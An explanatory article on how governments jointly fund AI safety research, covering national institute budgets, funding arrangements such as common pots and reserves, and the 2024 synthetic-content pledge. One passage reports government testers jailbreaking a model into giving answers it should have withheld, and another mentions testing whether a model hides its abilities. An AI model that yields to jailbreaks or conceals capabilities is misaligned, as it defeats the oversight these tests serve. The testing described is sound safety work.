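# Joint funding of AI safety research by several governments

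## The national institutes and what they can spend

In joint funding of AI safety research, two or more governments put money, staff or computing towards the same research on the risks of advanced AI. The practice is new. In San Francisco in November 2024, a group of governments and foundations announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video or text that AI has made or altered. The UK has since led a second venture, the Alignment Project, which Canada and Australia joined. It funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and remain under human oversight.

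Synthetic content has many harmless uses, as the US standards agency NIST acknowledged in its fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Research on synthetic content deals with the harmful ones: sexual images of children or of adults who never consented, fraud, and impersonation. Alignment research deals with how the AI system itself behaves, whatever it produces. The obvious place for a government to fund either kind of research is its national AI safety institute, so what it can offer its partners depends a good deal on that institute's budget.

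### What an institute does

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and funds or does research on their safety. The UK and the US launched the first two in November 2023. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that by the end of 2024, Japan, the EU, South Korea, Singapore and Canada had followed, and Australia, France and Kenya had announced plans to do so.

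In a typical test, staff get access to a model, often before its release, and set it tasks where its help could be dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a hostile state. They also try to break the safeguards that should make the model refuse. In November 2024 the UK and US institutes tested the biology, hacking and software abilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Digital Watch reports that when the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards, the model gave answers it should have withheld.

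Institutes also write guidance, release testing software and pay for outside research. Few can order a company to do anything. The EU is the exception because its AI Office enforces the bloc's AI Act. One of the office's five specialised units works on safety. The US institute is part of NIST, while Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre. In Japan, many of the institute's staff, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry.

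The UK body has also been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the US one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has the same initials, so "the US institute" and "the Canadian institute" are clearer terms.

### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, which produced the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. Digital Watch dates the Network to that month, but the members' mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) dates the launch to 21 November 2024 in San Francisco and treats the Seoul Statement as the basis for it.

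Ten members founded the Network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of them had no institute yet, which is why the mission statement also includes "government mandated offices". Australia's institute seems to have opened only in early 2026. The US was the Network's first chair.

The mission statement sets out four areas of work, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results, build common testing practices (including joint tests), find shared ways to interpret test results, and involve countries at all levels of development. The statement does not specify a sum of money or require members to spend any.

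In December 2025 the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It gives the UK a new role as Network Coordinator but names no chair. The US still takes part, as shown by NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which presents the group's shared practices for automated testing under the new name.

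The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when the UK institute (AISI) listed them in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network had just met in Seoul and finished its first guidance document, which is for outside organisations that test AI systems. It now also goes by NAAIMES.

IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank paper, proposed joint funding to set up a secretariat, give the work some continuity and support members that lack resources. Neither the UK government's announcement nor the UK institute's account of the Seoul meeting mentions a shared budget, so money for joint research has to come from the members' own budgets or outside donors.

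### Four stages of public money

News reports tend to use "funding" for money at any point between a minister announcing it and a researcher receiving it. It helps to distinguish four stages.

- A *pledge* is a public statement that a funder intends to spend a sum. Example: South Korea said in November 2024 that it would commit $1.8 million a year for four years to research on synthetic content.
- An *appropriation* is a legislature's decision to let a public body spend a sum within a set period. Example: Congress provided up to $10 million for the US institute in fiscal 2026.
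- An *award* is a funder's decision to give a particular sum to a particular project. Example: when the UK institute opened a grant call on 5 March 2025, DSIT (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks.
- A *payment* is the transfer itself. Example: a university receives the first instalment of its grant.

DSIT says the figures in its research plans to 2029/2030 are a guide and will not necessarily match what it has spent by the end of each year (DSIT, 2025). It intends to move some funding between years when projects run late, reallocate money when a call attracts few applicants, and cut back investments that underperform.

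In the United States, a bill that authorises spending gives Congress a basis for appropriating money later but does not itself provide any. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the US institute into law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which the institute could not spend until Congress passed an appropriations act.

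The actual appropriation for fiscal 2026 is set out in two documents, and an official checking an American partner's budget has to read both. The first is the appropriations act, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The act releases money from the Treasury for the year ending 30 September 2026. The second is an explanatory statement that accompanies the act and specifies the institute's share. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), that statement has the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee.

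Contributions also differ in form. A *cash contribution* is money that the recipient can spend on whatever the fund's rules allow. An *in-kind contribution* is staff time, computing credits or other help in place of cash. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a large example from the UK's October 2026 Budget, a new AI Biosecurity Lab that gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab cannot pay salaries with the credits, and their stated value depends on what the two companies charge for their own models.

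### The budgets

Only the UK and the US have figures that can go straight into a yearly comparison.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the explanatory statement to the US act, which directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and up to $10 million to efforts through the US institute. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to put the institute into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right number. A Senate bill for fiscal 2027 was still a draft on 12 November 2026, judging by the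 date on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), so the 2026 figure is still the latest in law.

The UK institute has much more money. DSIT allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years, a total of £240 million over those four years. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million, equal to two years of the planned allocation, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the sum was in the Budget. HM Treasury did not say over how many years the institute will receive it, so it cannot be included in a yearly figure.

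For four more members, the only figures come from secondary sources: Digital Watch for Canada, the EU and Singapore, and Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* for Australia. These figures are best treated as leads to check with the government concerned, because Digital Watch's figure for the UK institute was much lower than the official one. Before DSIT published its plans, Digital Watch put the institute's funding at £100 million through 2030, but DSIT's allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 add up to £306 million.

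| Member | Published figure | Period | US dollars a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | 2026/27 to 2029/30; no period given for the £120m | About $80m, leaving out the £120m | Official plan: DSIT, HM Treasury |
| United States | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 (to 30 September 2026) | Up to $10m | Official appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ |
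| Canada | C$50m | Not stated | Not calculable | Unconfirmed: Digital Watch |
| European Union | €46.5m to set up the whole AI Office; no separate figure for its safety unit | Not stated | Not calculable | Unconfirmed: Digital Watch |
| Singapore | $50m grant, currency not stated | From October 2022, no end date given | Not calculable | Unconfirmed: Digital Watch |
| Australia | A$29.9m | Not stated | Not calculable | Unconfirmed: Longterm Wiki |
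| France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | No figure listed | – | – | Budget not established, which does not mean there is none |

The sterling conversion uses the October 2026 rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the same amount to S$205.2 million. These two rates imply a total of about US$39 million for Singapore if its grant is in Singapore dollars. Australia's total is about US$19 million at the rate NIST used in November 2024.

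The UK institute's planned budget is about eight times the American one, based on the only two firm figures in the table. The other institutes can't be ranked reliably, mainly because the table doesn't show how many years their funding covers. Canada's C$50 million, for example, would be C$10 million a year over five years or C$25 million a year over two. A partner that asks Canada to match a contribution needs to know the period.

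The sums also pay for different things. DSIT describes the UK allocation as funding to maintain current operations, which for a body that tests AI models must include staff and computing as well as research. Singapore's grant began about 19 months before the country introduced its institute in May 2024, so at least part of it probably funded the Digital Trust Centre's earlier work. The EU's money paid to set up an office that also enforces a law.

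Countries spend some of their AI safety money outside their national institutes. Most of NIST's AI funding in fiscal 2026 is separate from the US institute's $10 million. Australia's contribution to research on synthetic content, A$2.2 million a year, comes from its national science agency, CSIRO. South Korea's $1.8 million a year does go through its institute's programme, but it covers a single research topic and can't be used to estimate the institute's whole budget. The Japanese institute's budget would understate the work done there if the employers of its part-time staff pay part of the cost.

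Even when an institute's yearly budget is firm, only part of it could go into a joint fund. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the US institute has to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. Their salaries come out of the same $10 million. The UK institute has more money, but its £60 million a year is £6 million below the 2025/26 figure and also has to cover current operations. Without new money, such as the October 2026 Budget provided, an institute would have to cut existing work to contribute to a joint fund, or the contribution would have to come from another part of government.

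## Choosing how to combine money from several governments

Governments that fund research together must agree on who picks the projects and whether one country's money may pay another country's researchers. They have four main options, listed from the least to the most control given up.

- *Aligned funding*: each funder spends its own money through its own programme, guided by a common research agenda. The San Francisco pledge on synthetic content is an example.
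- *Separate purses*: the funders run one call and one review, and each then pays only for the projects it chooses, usually those of its own researchers.
- *Separate purses with a shared reserve*: the funders keep their own purses but set some money aside for highly ranked projects whose own funder has run out.
- *Common pot*: everyone pays into one account, and the money goes to the best proposals whatever country they come from.

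| Arrangement | Who signs the grant agreement | Who picks the projects | Whose law and audit apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned funding | Each funder, with its own researchers | Each funder, after its own review | Each funder's own |
| Separate purses | Each funder, with its own researchers | A shared panel ranks the proposals and each funder decides which to pay for | Each funder's own, often with a few common rules |
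| Separate purses with a shared reserve | Usually the researcher's home funder, even for reserve money | The shared panel, as far as the purses and the reserve stretch | The home funder's, plus the partners' agreement on the reserve |
| Common pot | One body on behalf of all the funders | The shared panel | Those of the body that holds the account, plus any conditions the contributors set |

Aligned funding is the quickest to set up. A ministry can use a programme it already runs, and its auditors see an ordinary domestic grant. But nobody compares proposals across borders, so two countries can pay for nearly the same study, or one country can fund a weak project while a better one elsewhere goes unfunded.

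Separate purses solve the comparison problem, because one panel reads every proposal. Each funder also knows the most it can spend and can defend every grant as money for its own universities. But a country's budget rarely matches its research talent. A country with many good researchers and a small budget runs out of money early, while a richer partner can still fund lower-ranked proposals.

A shared reserve can close that gap. The funders then need a further agreement on who pays in, who may draw on the reserve and what happens to any money left over. At least one of them also needs the legal power to pay for research abroad.

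A common pot is the easiest arrangement for researchers, who deal with one contract and one set of rules, and it lets the funders support proposals strictly in ranked order until the money runs out. It is the hardest for governments, because each one gives money to a body whose decisions it can't reverse and may later have to explain to its legislature why so much of the money went abroad.

### A worked example

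Suppose country A puts 8 million into a joint call, and countries B and C put in 1 million each. Every project takes place in a single country and costs 0.5 million, so the total of 10 million pays for 20 projects. Of the 20 best proposals, 12 come from A, 6 from B and 2 from C. The next four are all from A.

A common pot funds the best 20 projects. B pays in 1 million and its researchers receive 3 million, while A pays in 8 million and its researchers receive 6 million. In effect, A pays for four of B's six projects.

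With separate purses, B can afford only two of its six projects. A funds its 12, has 2 million left and spends it on the four proposals ranked 21st to 24th. The call still produces 20 projects, and no government pays for another's projects, but four of the 20 are weaker than the four B turned down.

If A puts 2 million of its 8 million into a reserve, its remaining 6 million covers its own 12 projects. B and C pay for two each, and the reserve pays for B's other four. The best 20 projects all get funded, as before.

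| Arrangement | A's researchers receive | B's researchers receive | C's researchers receive | Projects from the best 20 | Who pays for whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 6m | 3m | 1m | 20 | A covers 2m of B's costs |
| Separate purses | 8m | 1m | 1m | 16 | Each country pays only for its own |
| Separate purses, with 2m from A in reserve | 6m | 3m | 1m | 20 | A covers 2m of B's costs |

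The common pot and the reserve give the same result here, but they expose A to different risks. In a common pot, all 8 million could go abroad if the reviewers preferred other countries' proposals. With the reserve, A can lose no more than 2 million, and it knows that limit before the call opens.

A might object to being the only country that pays into the reserve. All three could instead pay in at the same rate, which would have to be 25%. A would keep exactly the 6 million it needs, B and C would keep 0.75 million each, and the reserve of 2.5 million would cover the 2.25 million that B lacks and the 0.25 million that C lacks. A would still pay 2 million towards B's projects, but the rule would look more even-handed.

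Aligned funding would at best give the same result as separate purses, since A would have 8 million for its own researchers and B only 1 million. But without a joint ranking, nobody would know that B had turned down four better projects.

Real joint calls mostly fund projects with partners in several countries, so one country running out of money does more damage. If each of B's four unfunded projects also had a partner in A, B's shortage would stop A's part of the work too, even though A had the money to fund it.

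### What European funders did

The best evidence on these choices comes from ERA-NET, a scheme that the European Commission launched in 2002 to help national funders run joint calls. In official documents on the scheme, a "virtual common pot" means separate purses, a "real common pot" means a common pot, and "mixed mode" means separate purses with a shared reserve.

The *Survey on joint activities in individual ERA-NETs* is based on answers from the networks' coordinators in the winter of 2006/07. Of 56 calls that were finished, under way or planned, 36 used separate purses, 15 used a common pot and 5 used the mixed mode. All 15 common-pot calls came from just five networks, so the arrangement was less popular than that number suggests.

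Only the calls with separate purses ran into funding gaps. Coordinators described how they handled the gap in 23 cases, sometimes giving more than one answer. In ten cases, the national funder that was short found more money. In eight, the partners skipped projects, and in two they went ahead without the partner who had no funding. But in seven, some funders closed the gap by paying for researchers in other countries. So funders that would not join a common pot were sometimes willing to pay for research abroad once they had seen a good project.

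In 14 of the 56 calls in the survey, only national rules applied. In 29, the partners agreed on some common rules in addition to the national ones. Twelve calls had one set of rules for everybody, and all of them used a common pot.

Common pots then became rarer. By the time of *The ERA-NET scheme from FP6 to Horizon 2020* (Niehoff, 2014), separate purses accounted for 79.8% of call budgets and common pots for 3.1%. The remaining 17.1% was mixed mode. (The report prints 83.0% for the mixed-mode total, but the two figures behind it add up to 17.1%.) In *An assessment of the impact of the FP7 ERA-NET scheme*, Doussineau, Harrap and colleagues (2014) found no common-pot calls in 2013, even though the Commission had been promoting common pots and the mixed mode. They concluded that national bodies did not want to fund research in other countries, and also pointed to legal barriers, particularly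 for ministries, which have less freedom than research agencies in how they spend.

The mixed mode spread where the EU contributed money. Under a variant called ERA-NET Plus, the EU added its own money to a call on condition that the funders followed the ranking. Niehoff reports that about 90% of those calls used the mixed mode. They were also much larger, averaging €19.1 million, compared with €7.8 million for ordinary calls in the same period. The EU money probably explains much of the difference in size, so the difference can't be credited to the funding mode alone.

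Even then, funders left an average of about 18% of the EU's contribution to ERA-NET Plus unused, according to *Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020* (Gøtke, Amanatidou and colleagues, 2016). This happened mainly because some countries' researchers won too few projects to use up their national budget, and the EU's share depended on national spending. Officials should therefore expect the final awards to total less than the partners' commitments, unless the partners can move money around.

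From 2014, a successor scheme called ERA-NET Cofund reimbursed up to 33% of the partners' project spending, and each network decided how to divide that EU money. ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015) covers nine of the first networks. Two-thirds of them put between 30% and 50% of the EU money into a reserve and shared out the rest among the funders. The others planned to put all of it into a common pot, so some funders might get none. At a training event for network managers, PLATFORM (2015) also described it as good practice to split the EU money between a common pot and proportional shares.

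These networks had a strong reason to avoid gaps, because the EU calculated its contribution using only the projects ranked above the first one the partners could not fund. Suppose that in the worked example B's third project ranked eighth. B would have no money left for it, so only the first seven projects would count. ERA-LEARN found that networks dealt with this in several ways. Some limited the number of full proposals from each country's researchers, typically so that the total requested was between 2 and 3.5 times the national budget. Others asked funders to add money after the first round.

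WaterWorks2014, a network for water research, shows how well a reserve can work. Its partners used 94% of the budget they had committed. National money made up 67% of the funding, EU money divided among the funders made up 22%, and a common reserve of EU money for filling gaps made up the other 11%. It also helped that at least three countries raised their budgets after seeing the first-round proposals and that one partner gave up its share of the EU money, as Gøtke and colleagues report.

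ERA-HDHL, a network for research on nutrition and health, was more cautious. It used between 30% and 50% of its EU project money to fill funding gaps, but no partner could draw more from this reserve than it had itself spent on projects, or more than a quarter of the reserve. Under those limits, B in the worked example could draw only 0.5 million from A's reserve, enough for one more project, and three of B's best would still go unfunded. A cap of a quarter makes more sense for ERA-HDHL's 19 partners than for a group of three. Anyone copying rules from a larger fund should first test them on likely results.

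The reserves in these networks held EU money. The EU was due to supply about 30% of the €728.5 million planned for the first 27 Cofund networks, and ERA-HDHL's partners agreed that no partner would ever have to put national money into the common part. A fund set up by the national AI safety institutes would have no outside money unless a foundation, a company or the EU contributed. Without it, one of the governments would have to take the role of country A.

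Joint calls also take work. In the survey by Gøtke and colleagues, 28% of the people coordinating a Cofund network, who do most of the administration, thought the costs outweighed the benefits, compared with about 18% of the other partners. However, 37% of respondents to the survey by Doussineau and colleagues said that taking part had led to a larger national budget for the subject. These were the participants' own accounts, and nobody knows what they would have spent otherwise.

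The evidence is weakest on research results. Niehoff noted a clear lack of evidence on what the funded projects had achieved, so Niehoff's work can't show whether common pots produced better science than keeping each government's money separate. Such networks have also become less common. According to ERA-LEARN's *Annual Report 2022*, 89 networks of public funders were active in January 2022, 31 ended during the year and no new ones started.

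### Letting one funder review for all

A small institute may not have the staff to review dozens of proposals, or may not want to set up a joint panel with its partners. In the lead-agency procedure, one funder does the reviewing for everybody. Science Europe's *Practical Guide to Three Approaches to Cross-border Collaboration* (2014) sets out how it works:

1. The funders agree which of them will lead.
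2. Researchers in the different countries write one joint application and submit it to that funder.
3. The lead agency organises the review and recommends approval or rejection.
4. Each partner makes its own formal decision from the lead agency's documents. It should normally follow the recommendation and give reasons if it does not.
5. Each funder pays for the part of the project in its own country, and no money crosses a border.

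Without a shared procedure for application and review, an international team has to apply to each funder separately and get approval from all of them. A good project can go unfunded because two panels disagree, and the funders pay for two reviews.

If the funder with the largest share of a project's cost always leads, the funder in a country with high salaries will end up doing most of the work. Funders can avoid this by comparing months of staff time instead of cost. They can also take turns leading, or make one funder the permanent lead. Science Europe notes that the permanent lead is usually the funder that approves a smaller share of applications, because that funder may worry about having to pay for projects it can't afford or would have rejected.

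The largest current example is Weave, which twelve European funders started in 2021 (Science Europe, *'Weave' Launches to Transform the Way Cross-border Research is Funded*, 2021). Teams from two or three countries or regions apply to one funder, which handles the whole procedure, according to FWO, the Flemish research funder. The money stays separate because, under the rules of the German funder, DFG (2024), each agency pays only for the part of the project in its own country. One evaluation leads to a separate contract in each country, according to FNRS (2026), the funder for French-speaking Belgium.

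Researchers can choose which Weave funder to apply to, so they have a reason to pick the one with the best odds. To discourage this, the agencies aim for a similar success rate of 20%, according to *Strong network for European research* by SNSF, the Swiss funder. Weave saves reviewing effort and makes international projects easier to approve, but in Switzerland at least it brings no new money, because SNSF pays for these projects out of its normal programme.

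For AI safety institutes, the procedure would suit a large partner that has reviewers and a small one that doesn't. The small partner would keep the final say over its own money, but its budget would still limit how many projects it could fund. For example, the lead agency might recommend six projects from country B when B could afford only two.

A funder that only wants to bring in a few foreign specialists doesn't need a joint call. Some funders let a national grant pay the costs of a co-investigator abroad. The grant goes to the home university, which passes on the foreign share. Science Europe points out that this needs no separate application and no decision by a foreign agency. Two funders can also agree to let their grants pay for co-investigators in each other's countries, and check from time to time that the amounts going each way are acceptable to both.

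### Permanent programmes and Horizon Europe

Common pots seem to work better in permanent programmes than in one-off calls. The Human Frontier Science Program, which funds basic research in the life sciences, has run for decades. Its members pay into a central budget, and an organisation in Strasbourg awards the grants on scientific merit, without reserving a share for each country. The Belmont Forum, a group of funders that supports research on environmental change, mostly keeps its members' money separate. Members choose which calls to join and review proposals together, but each normally funds the researchers in its own country.

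Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, is a far larger common pot. A country outside the EU can become "associated" by signing an agreement and paying into the programme. Its researchers can then apply to the parts of the programme that the agreement covers, on the same terms as researchers in member states. The European Commission and its agencies run the calls for proposals and sign the grant agreements under EU rules.

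The payment consists of an operational contribution, which goes towards research, and a participation fee, which goes towards running the programme. The UK's operational contribution depends on the size of its economy relative to the EU's. EUbusiness puts the UK's average payment at almost €2.6 billion a year for Horizon Europe and the Copernicus satellite programme together. If British researchers win too much funding relative to what the UK pays, an automatic mechanism corrects the contribution. A country can therefore receive more from the common pot than it pays in, but only within a limit.

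The EU's agreements with Canada (European Union, 2024) and South Korea (European Union, 2025) both include rules for calculating and automatically correcting the operational contribution. Canada's payments rise from €16.1 million in 2024 to €21.4 million in 2025, €26.8 million in 2026 and €32.1 million in 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission releases details of Canada’s contribution to EU’s framework programme* (2024). The 2026 payment is about 1% of the UK's yearly average, although Canada's economy is more than half the size of the UK's. Canada joined only Pillar II, the part of the programme that covers global challenges and industry, but the gap is far too wide for that alone to explain it, so the EU evidently does not apply one formula based on the size of the economy to every country.

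At least five of the Network's ten members now take part in the programme. The EU runs it, and France takes part as an EU member state. The UK has been associated since the start of 2024, and Canada signed its agreement that July. South Korea joined on 17 July 2025, becoming the first Asian country to do so (Eunews, 2025). Japan has also negotiated to join, so its position is worth checking before planning a call.

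On paper, half the Network already shares a fund with a working legal framework, but it is unclear whether any call specifically for AI safety has used it. An associated country can't direct its payment to that subject. The payment lets its researchers compete in whatever calls the EU opens, and an institute that wants money for a particular line of alignment research would first have to persuade the EU to include it. Association is therefore a useful extra source of grants for researchers, but a poor substitute for a fund that the institutes control.

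### Should each country get its money back?

In European research policy, *juste retour*, or fair return, is the idea that each country should get back roughly what it pays in. Separate purses guarantee this in full, while a common pot gives each country whatever its researchers win.

The practical argument for a guarantee is that governments may not pay without one. European funders mostly chose not to use common pots, though they had years to try them, and a minister can more easily defend a contribution that will support researchers at home. A guarantee also protects countries that are new to the field. If country C's two proposals had come 21st and 22nd, under a common pot it would have contributed its million and its researchers would have received nothing to help them build expertise.

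A guarantee also discourages countries from relying on others to pay. Suppose B cuts its payment to the common pot from 1 million to 0.5 million. The fund can now afford 19 projects instead of 20, and the lowest-ranked project, which may well be another country's, is dropped. B saves half a million, and its researchers probably still get 3 million. With separate purses, B would lose one of its own two projects after the same cut. This is a real concern. Niehoff found that countries' commitments to ERA-NET calls were often out of proportion to their research capacity, and that some ambitious countries stayed out because others would not match their money.

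A full guarantee, however, sends money to weaker projects, 2 million out of 10 in the example. The loss could be worse in a small field such as alignment research, where the strongest groups may be concentrated in a few places, regardless of which governments have money. A also gets more from B's projects than a count of grants would suggest. If a team in B publishes a better way to test whether an AI model is hiding what it can do, A's institute can use it the next day. That argument is weaker when the aim is to train people at home or when the results are too sensitive to publish.

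How much a guarantee lowers the quality of the funded projects depends on how highly the refused projects ranked. If B's four were all in the top ten, turning them down to fund A's next four, in places 21 to 24, would be a serious waste. If B's four came 17th to 20th, the reviewers might hardly have been able to tell them apart from A's. Some of the networks that ERA-LEARN surveyed relied on such small differences when they planned to let several projects share the same score, so that the funders could choose among them according to who had money left.

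Funders can also agree to a partial guarantee. A contributor can protect itself with an earmark, as Canada has done in the Alignment Project. In a common pot, an earmark doesn't affect which projects are funded as long as enough of that country's proposals rank high. Otherwise, it funds a weaker project or leaves money unspent. The partners can also balance payments over several calls instead of one, which gives a country time to recover from a bad year.

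For a fund among the national institutes, separate purses with a modest reserve look like the best starting point, if the largest contributor agrees to fill most of the reserve. That contributor would know its maximum loss in advance, and the smaller partners could keep their own money in their own countries. If the partners also want a guaranteed return, they should set it below 100%. In the example, A gets back 6 million of its 8 million when the best 20 projects win, so a guarantee of 75% would not have changed any awards.

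## Checking what a joint pledge contains: the $11 million for synthetic-content research

The San Francisco pledge is aligned funding, so no account ever held the full $11 million, and no single office can report what the money bought. An official who wants to know has to trace each part of the total separately.

### The six lines

The fact sheet NIST published on 20 November 2024 lists six contributions. Three come from the governments of the United States (through USAID, its foreign aid agency), Australia and South Korea. The other three come from the Knight Foundation, an American foundation best known for supporting journalism; the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023; and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder.

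| Funder | Promise, with the verb used in the fact sheet | Period | One year, US$ million | All stated years, US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | "is designating" $3.8m | US fiscal year 2025 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| CSIRO, Australia | "is investing" A$2.2m a year | No end date | 1.42 | 1.42 (one year only) |
| South Korea | "will commit" $1.8m a year | Four years | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| Knight Foundation | "is committing" $3m | Not stated | 3.00 | 3.00 |
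| AI Safety Fund | "will contribute" $1m | Not stated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | "has been pledged" $250,000 | 2025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 11.27 | 16.67 |

NIST does not explain how it arrived at "more than $11 million". It probably counted one year of each annual promise, which gives $11.27 million. Counting all four Korean years gives $16.67 million, which NIST would be unlikely to describe as "more than $11 million". Counting all four Korean years but excluding the American and Australian money gives $11.45 million, which also fits, but there is no obvious reason to exclude those two contributions, especially since the United States was the host.

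On the one-year count, governments supply $7.02 million, or 62% of the total. Only three of the Network's ten members pledged anything; Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the UK did not. A reader who saw the figure in a statement about the ten members could easily assume that all ten were paying.

The fact sheet describes the private contributors as "leading philanthropies". That description only partly fits the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the pledged money therefore came from companies whose products can generate synthetic content.

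USAID's $3.8 million was the largest contribution and the least specific. It was meant to strengthen "capacity building, research, and deployment of safe and responsible AI" in the countries USAID worked with, "including" research on the risks of synthetic content. USAID could have spent most of the money on training officials or introducing AI systems and still have kept its promise. Without its contribution, the one-year total falls to $7.47 million and the governments' share to 43%. The pledge therefore promised at least $7.47 million specifically for synthetic content, and anything more depended on how USAID chose to spend its money.

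The U.S. AI Safety Institute itself promised nothing. A month before the meeting, its *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* had called on public and private funders to support research on the subject, but it offered them only a contact address and no money. The institute had little to give, since its yearly budget was slightly smaller than the pledge's one-year total.

Within two days of the pledge, Jackson (2024) wrote in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that more than $11 million "was allocated" to research on AI-generated content, which made the pledge sound like money already handed out. The fact sheet names no projects or recipients. Most of its wording is about future spending, and the one clear exception, CSIRO's "is investing", could equally describe work CSIRO was already paying for.

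### The research agenda

According to the fact sheet, the funders made their commitments in response to a joint research agenda. That agenda was still an outline in November 2024, when the Network collected comments on it at the San Francisco meeting. The full text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), came out on 14 July 2025, almost eight months after the pledge. Australia and Canada led the work.

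Much of the agenda concerns ways of showing where content came from. A watermark is a signal built into an image, recording or text. Metadata is information attached to the file, such as a record of who made it and how it has changed. A detector can look for such marks or judge from the content alone whether a machine produced it. The Network concluded that none of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. Attackers can remove even strong watermarks, and detectors give probabilities that many users find hard to interpret.

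The agenda has four priority areas, in no order of importance:

- Safeguards inside AI models. One proposed topic is how to stop a model from producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Another is how well safeguards survive fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a particular use. Even small and apparently harmless adjustments can weaken them.
- Tests of existing transparency methods. Researchers lack realistic benchmarks for how well watermarks withstand removal, tampering and forgery in images, sound, video and text. They also need to study privacy, since a watermark that is hard to remove could be used to track the person who made the content.
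- Effects on society. The Network wants studies of how synthetic content spreads, what it does to public trust, and whether people understand the labels they see. It also asks whether someone could misuse a labelling system to discredit genuine footage.
- New or improved methods. Existing text watermarks do not survive translation into another language, for example, and some detectors are more likely to flag essays by people writing in English as a second language.

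Nine of the ten members supported the agenda. The United States did not, and the document gives no reason. The US had chaired the Network, hosted the meeting and made the largest contribution on the one-year count, so without its support the agenda was much less connected to the money.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* doesn't bind its nine supporters. They agreed to use it as a reference when planning their work, but each still decides its own priorities. The copy published by the Canadian government contains no budget or call for proposals and doesn't set up a shared account. A researcher with an idea for a watermark that survives translation could learn from the agenda that nine members thought the problem important, but would still have to find a funder.

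It's also unclear who was responsible for following up. Slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute list synthetic content as the first of the Network's three tracks of work, alongside testing and risk assessment. They show the Network's chair as undecided from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 until July, so for most of the time between the pledge and the agenda, the Network had no settled chair to ask the six funders what they had done.

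### What happened to the money

For each line, an official would want to know who received the money, whether researchers could compete for it, what they published, and whether the funder would have spent the money on the subject without the pledge. Few of these answers are public. Their absence is weak evidence that no research took place, because a funder may pay for relevant work without mentioning the pledge. But without them, an outsider can't confirm that the pledge led to any research.

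#### USAID

USAID's $3.8 million contribution was for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, but the US government closed the agency in 2025. It is unclear whether USAID had awarded any of the money before it closed, whether another part of the government took over the commitment, or whether the money went unspent. NIST's fact sheet, last updated in February 2025, still lists the full amount.

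The State Department took over what remained of USAID's work, so it is the place to ask for an award number, which can be looked up in the US government's public database of grants and contracts. Without an award number, this third of the one-year total should not be counted as funding that researchers received.

#### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund's $1 million is the easiest part of the pledge to trace. The fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) describes a funding call that included synthetic content and opened less than four weeks after the San Francisco meeting. The call ran from 16 December 2024 to 31 January 2025 and offered up to $500,000 for projects lasting no more than a year.

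Most of the call was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. "Synthetic media authentication" was the last of its five topics. The fund asked for tests of how well watermarks, signed metadata and digital fingerprints resist removal, tampering and forgery, which is very close to the second area of the Network's agenda. But the call doesn't mention the Network, and the fact sheet had described a different purpose for the money, namely safeguards in AI models that reduce risks from what they produce. The fund also required proposals to apply directly to the most advanced models, which would have ruled out many of the social studies on the agenda.

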